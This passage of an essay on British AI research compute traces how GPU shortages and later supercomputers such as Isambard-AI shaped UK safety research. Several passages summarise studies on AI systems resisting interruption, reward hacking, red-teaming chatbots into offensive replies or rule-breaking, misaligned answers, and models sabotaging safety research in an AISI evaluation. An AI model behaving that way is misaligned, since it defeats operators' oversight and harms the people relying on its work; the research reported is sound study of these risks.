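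A university without engineers who can run a job on hundreds of GPUs will do small experiments even if it has the GPUs. People raised the skills to understand and use compute more often than any other issue with the UK government's panel, although many of them came from businesses. Data was another obstacle. In the Turing Institute's survey, 45% said using data from several sources was a significant or moderate barrier.

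The UK government has since treated expertise as separate from compute. In its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, it asks applicants for some evidence that their progress is "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". Few British groups could have provided this evidence in 2021, because few had ever used a large machine. A shortage of engineers is also hard to separate from a shortage of compute, because universities without a large cluster have little reason to hire a cluster specialist.

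Academic research can shift towards theory without anyone changing subject if researchers who want to work on large models leave for companies and theorists stay. The panel heard that the lack of GPUs made it harder for British universities to hire and keep AI researchers. But CSET found that most American academics did not consider compute a major reason they might leave for industry. That result comes from people who had stayed, so it may understate the effect. Companies also offered higher pay, colleagues and unreleased models, and someone who left for all these reasons cannot easily say how much each mattered.

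Academics get jobs and grants by publishing new ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues compared leading language-processing papers from universities and companies. The company papers often dealt with engineering topics, such as splitting training across many chips or keeping it stable, which were mostly absent from the academic ones. The researchers suggest that small improvements in a well-explored area are worth more to a company than to an academic.

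These incentives may also have made the shortage worse. One respondent to the Georgetown survey complained that reviewers often rejected papers for having too few experiments when the researchers had lacked the compute to run more. An academic who expects that response has a reason to avoid topics that need many experiments, and both compute and publishing would then explain the choice.

Safety theory in Britain came before JADE and GPT-3. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford worked out mathematically how to stop a learning system from resisting or seeking interruption by its operators. The same year, Marta Kwiatkowska and other Oxford researchers released *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which applied formal verification to image classifiers. The later Oxford and Cambridge papers on incentives and reward hacking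 continued this kind of work.

The shortage did not turn the theorists to theory, because they were already working on it, and more GPUs would not have improved a proof about every possible reward function. They might still have moved on to large models if they had been able to. Some Oxford researchers worked on GPT-3 once OpenAI gave them access.

### DeepMind in London

DeepMind is a useful comparison because it was in London, like UCL, Imperial and King's, and hired from many of the same universities. In 2022 its researchers published two safety studies of a kind that no British university produced on its own.

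*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to find faults in another. In the simplest version, a model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A separate classifier then flagged more than 18,000 of the replies as offensive. People writing questions by hand would have taken far longer to find so many.

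A British machine could have handled that version of the experiment. Gopher takes up 560 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would have fitted on two Wilkes3 servers. If each question and its reply totalled 100 tokens, half a million pairs would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, excluding the chatbot's standing instructions, which software can process once and reuse. Even at 1% of peak speed, that is about 2,500 A100 GPU-hours, a third of Baskerville's largest standard job. The obstacle for British academics was that they did not have Gopher. They could have tried the method on GPT-J, but the results would have been for a model with one forty-seventh as many parameters.

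The second study needed further training and paid participants as well as access to a model. In *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained a chatbot called Sparrow from Chinchilla. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not pretending to be human, and paid people to judge its answers and try to make it break the rules. They then used those judgements to train it further. People who tried to trick the retrained Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

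The Sparrow paper has more than 30 authors, while TruthfulQA has three. To repeat the Sparrow project, a university would have needed Chinchilla's parameters, enough GPUs to train the model further, engineers, and money for the human judges. DeepMind had all of these, so comparing the two papers cannot show which resource British universities lacked most. DeepMind's managers could also assign dozens of people to a single project, which a professor with a few PhD students cannot do.

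Perez was a doctoral student at New York University when he did the work at DeepMind, so an academic could quickly start working on very large models once inside a company. However, he gained the model, the machines and experienced colleagues at the same time.

Even with plenty of compute, some of DeepMind's researchers chose theory, as *Agent Incentives* shows.

### Universities abroad

Academics in other countries also did safety research on a small scale. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied reward hacking at American universities and trained fairly small systems. The British-led proof about reward hacking had a co-author at Mila in Montreal, one of the Canadian institutes with hundreds of GPUs for AI. These are only a few papers, but they suggest that much of what looks like a British pattern was common to universities generally. That could be because academics everywhere were short of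 compute or because they like problems that a few people can solve.

When academics had access to very large machines, they used them to build models. Besiroglu and colleagues identify ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences, as the largest self-supervised model trained by an academic-led team. Self-supervised models learn from raw data without human labels. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but still used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

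Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models trained outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute this to government-backed laboratories that provide money and compute. France's public supercomputer made BLOOM possible. In each country the machines came with a large organised project and people to run it, so it is hard to say what compute alone would have achieved.

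These projects suggest that a shortage of compute kept academics elsewhere from training large models, but they are much weaker evidence about safety research, because ProtT5-XXL was built for biology and BLOOM mainly to give researchers an open multilingual model. A British university with a machine like France's might have used it for the Turing Foundation Model, or for more quantum chemistry, before anyone used it to study why models behave in unintended ways.

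## What happened once more compute arrived?

Two safety papers from 2026 credit Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, with making their experiments possible. For one of them, researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. If a lack of compute had been holding back British safety research on large models, more of that research should have appeared once the shortage eased, and some did. But better open-weight models, free training software and new safety grants arrived in the same few years and may also have contributed. Isambard-AI was far too small to train anything like AI companies' largest models.

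### The new machines

The 2023 compute review recommended that the government provide at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators by that summer. Britain did not get a machine of that size until 2025. The 2023 spring budget set aside £100 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for AI. The government tripled that sum in November, on the first day of its international AI Safety Summit, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*.

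Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, came first and entered the TOP500 ranking the same month. Isambard-AI took longer. It was due to have 168 accelerators by March 2024 and about 5,300 more by that September, according to the grant terms in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*. The first batch was running by summer 2024. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, switched on the full machine on 18 July 2025, according to Digital Health's *UK’s Compute Roadmap will harness AI to develop medical cures* (2025). That was almost ten months later than planned, but still quick for a supercomputer. University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) says that such projects often take three to five years.

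Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with an H100, the GPU that followed the A100. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine could train GPT-3 in 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (5,448 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) seconds, or about 40 hours. JADE 2 would have needed 192 days.

The government rates AIRR at 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. This rating is about four times the peak speed used in this calculation because it is based on 8-bit numbers and a feature that skips zeros. Even by the lower figure, Isambard-AI has about 20 times the combined peak speed of all the national machines open to machine learning researchers at the end of 2022.

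The companies had also scaled up their training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower projection for the largest models of late 2026, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of electricity and that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The new machine can therefore show what British researchers do when they have enough compute for a model of GPT-3's size, but not what they would do with enough for the largest models of 2026.

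### Who got the time

AI safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. Under the grant terms, the money was for research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", and for universities and public bodies more widely. In an early call for pilot projects, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, UKRI also gave AI safety as an example of the basic research it wanted.

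Later calls had other priorities. In June 2025 the UK government invited proposals on fundamental AI research (especially embodied AI, such as robots), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The 2026 call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. UKRI's *AI open access call* lists its priorities as engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A safety researcher could have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software tools, but would have had to argue that the project would speed up science.

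The table shows the main ways to get time on Isambard-AI. The last column converts each award into training runs of GPT-3's size, at about 220,000 GPU-hours each. The UK government announced the limits for the first science call, and those for start-ups come from University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The other limits come from Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

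| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | GPT-3-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and trials, any organisation | Up to 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 0.1 |
| AI open access | Science priorities, any organisation | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 0.2 to 6 |
| First AI for Science call | Science priorities | 200,000 to 1 million | 0.9 to 4.5 |
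| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a government fund | Up to 1 million | Up to 4.5 |

The Gateway route suits safety researchers best because it is open to any AI-related project and has no closing date. Its 10,000 GPU-hours are nearly enough to train the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the UK government guaranteed dedicated time on AIRR to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The time is for evaluating models, trying to make them fail and analysing the most serious risks, and AISI decides how to divide it among its projects. The government did not specify what share of the machine AISI would get, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said more detail was needed.

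Research projects initially used little of the capacity of the first part of Isambard-AI. According to the University of Bristol, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours in roughly the first five months of 2025, an average of about 1,700 each. The 168 chips then running could have supplied about 650,000 GPU-hours. Testing and government work may have taken some of the rest.

Researchers were interested in using compute despite the low use. In evidence published with the roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) reported that UKRI's AI GPU cluster had been oversubscribed by 350% the previous year. DSIT also described how researchers at UCL and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained RETFound, a model that detects disease in eye scans, on 8 to 16 A100s for a month. They kept the same research subject but reduced the scans from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 ×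 128, partly because compute was limited and partly because the data had to be stored securely.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation which found that 43 British universities had run 414 projects on AIRR by November 2026. The evaluation also found that capacity had met demand during the period it covered, so an academic with a suitable project had a good chance of getting compute in that period. The 414 projects cover every subject, so the total does not show how many were about safety.

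### Conditions on large awards

When the compute review came out in March 2023, five AI policy researchers objected that it planned to hand out large amounts of compute without asking how people would use it. Whittlestone and colleagues worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge, GovAI and OpenAI, and wrote in a personal capacity. They made four proposals:

- Researchers who wanted more compute from AIRR should meet extra requirements, such as showing that they would use it responsibly or letting outsiders review their systems.
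- Companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them.
- Compute providers should check the identity of their very largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
- AIRR should offer API access to companies' most advanced models as well as compute.

They argued that compute is easier to oversee than data, algorithms or talent because it is concentrated in a few places, easy to count and hard to copy. Most researchers would never reach the thresholds, so the rules would not slow them down.

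UKRI adopted little of this for its 2026 call. One of the four assessment criteria is how well applicants explain the ethical issues their project raises and how they would manage them. But the same criteria apply to a request for 50,000 GPU-hours and one for 1.4 million. Applicants review each other's proposals, up to five each, and may not be experts in AI risk. UKRI then chooses partly at random among the proposals that pass a quality threshold. The application form also has an unscored section on "trusted research", UKRI's term for protecting research from hostile states and other threats, which works partly as an identity check.

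UKRI released some large awards in stages to test competence rather than safety. Under an earlier route for innovators, it held back part of the computing time until applicants had shown that their work ran properly and could be scaled up.

The case for a special review of the largest awards is weaker than it was in 2023. At 40% utilisation, 1.4 million GPU-hours provide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to what Google used for PaLM in 2022. By late 2026 that was about a fiftieth of the lower projection for the largest models. GPU-hours are also a poor guide to danger, because someone could fine-tune an open-weight model for a harmful purpose with a tiny fraction of the smallest award.

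The fourth proposal has held up better. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that if the aim was for academics to scrutinise the most advanced models, API access might achieve this more directly than a supercomputer. The published routes into AIRR offer GPU-hours but no access to companies' models.

### Safety projects on Isambard-AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is the clearest case of safety research that needed a lot of compute. The text used to train language models includes news, fiction and arguments about AI, much of it about systems that deceive or harm people. The researchers suspected that a model might learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave and act accordingly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with different mixtures of text about AI. Adding more text in which AI behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and the effect persisted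 through later training. The researchers left open whether it would prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour.

The researchers could not have used an API instead of these training runs, because they had to control what the models were trained on. They wrote that their "compute-intensive research was only made possible" by Isambard-AI and two other supporters, Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference.

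In theory, the older machines could have trained these models. If each model was trained on 500 billion tokens, one training run would take 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5 × 10¹¹ tokens), or about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows how long that would take on each machine at the utilisation assumed for it earlier.

| Hardware | Time to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| One JADE 2 server, 8 V100s | 2.2 years |
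| Largest standard Baskerville job, 32 A100s | 60 days |
| All of Wilkes3, 320 A100s | 6 days |
| All of Isambard-AI, 5,448 GH200s | Under 3 hours |

On Baskerville, each model would have taken six consecutive jobs of the maximum permitted length, and the experiment needed several models to compare. Imperial's physicists received 300,000 GPU-hours on Baskerville, which would have been enough for about six models. So Britain had the chips for this experiment in 2022, but a safety group would have needed an award as large as the physicists' to run it. Isambard-AI made awards of that size much more common.

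*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also thanks Bristol for making its "compute-intensive research" possible. Consistency training teaches a model to respond consistently, for example by giving the same answer when a question is reworded. If the model already behaves badly, the training can entrench that behaviour.

It is less clear that this project needed a new machine. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model can take less than two A100 GPU-hours, so a thousand such runs would have fitted easily within one standard Baskerville job. Generating large numbers of answers to train on could have taken much more GPU time. Researchers given free computer time have good reason to thank the provider warmly, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence about what they would have done without it.

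Both projects may be better evidence about British safety research in general than about universities. Isambard-AI is also open to companies, charities and public bodies, where safety researchers increasingly work.

At UCL, Pontus Stenetorp's BritLLM project is using the machine to build open multilingual language models. Stenetorp told the University of Bristol that the team also hoped to find out how much language models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise it. That question matters for safety, although Stenetorp did not describe the project as safety research. In France and elsewhere, academics who got a very large machine also mostly used it to build models.

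### What else had changed

Far more large models existed by the time Isambard-AI opened. DSIT counts 165 models released in 2024, compared with 30 in 2022, that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Many were open-weight, including the Qwen2.5 models in the Oxford persona study. API access was also much cheaper. DSIT reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost 99% less per token than earlier models.

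Training a model from scratch also required fewer engineers. The *Alignment Pretraining* team used free software and datasets from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and other groups, so they did not have to write the programs that divide training among many GPUs or collect the training text. In 2021 a British group with the same number of GPU-hours would have had to do much more of this work.

Safety research also received new money. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is about a stage of training between pre-training and fine-tuning that developers can use to shape a model's values. It was funded by the Alignment Project of AISI, which did not exist before 2023, and by Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The researchers also used AI, under supervision, to help plan and run their experiments, so a small team could do more than it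 could have in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic published work on similar training methods in spring 2026, which gave outside researchers results to check and build on.

These changes are hard to separate because several came from the same government departments and agencies. The consistency training team, for example, thanked AISI and DSIT for support as well as Bristol for compute. Comparing types of research would help. If compute was the main obstacle, experiments that require training from scratch should have increased fastest after July 2025. If closed models were the main obstacle, studies of how models work internally should have increased as soon as good open-weight models appeared, whether or not Isambard-AI was running. *Alignment Pretraining* required training from scratch, but two or three papers are too few to settle this.

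### Access by agreement

AISI has dedicated compute and government backing, but model owners still decide what it can see. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants in a simulated AI company. The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, one of them an early version that Anthropic had not yet released. AISI could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, and more GPUs would not have changed that.

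In late 2026 outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other American organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed area, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

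None of these evaluators is a university. They can study unreleased models and the companies' own safeguards only as long as the companies agree, and no public supercomputer could have given them that access. A British academic with a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI has more freedom to choose a question and publish the answer, but can study only open-weight models or models they have trained themselves.

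### The position in late 2026

The official evaluation warned that demand for AIRR was beginning to approach capacity, especially as start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI fund received time on it. Salmon also describes a Technopolis study which found that national machines supply just under a third of the compute academics use. That share is probably too high, because the survey respondents were more likely than average to use those machines.

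The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge, in place of Dawn among the AIRR services open to new users. A set of services called the National Compute Resource is also replacing the old Tier 2 machines. Baskerville's successor, also called Baskerville, cost £18 million and is open to every discipline, according to the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Birmingham could apply to test it from October 2026, and Morris and Missier, in *Early access*, expect it to be fully running from April 2027.

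The new Baskerville has 176 GPUs, compared with 184 in the original when it opened, but they are Nvidia B200s. Baskerville Supercomputing Centre's *National Compute Resource* lists a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU at 16-bit precision, seven times that of an A100. At 40% utilisation, together they could train GPT-3 in about 23 days. Each server has 1.44 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run four copies of BLOOM at once.

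The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, to 420 AI exaFLOPS. If the compute used for the largest models keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow about 64-fold in the same five years. British researchers would then fall further behind the companies even if the expansion is on time.

UKRI is also funding research that would make large machines less necessary. In June 2026 it announced £60 million for two AI laboratories, led by UCL and Oxford. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast centralised computing power. Some British academics will therefore work on small models because a funder chose that subject, even when they could apply for time on a large machine.
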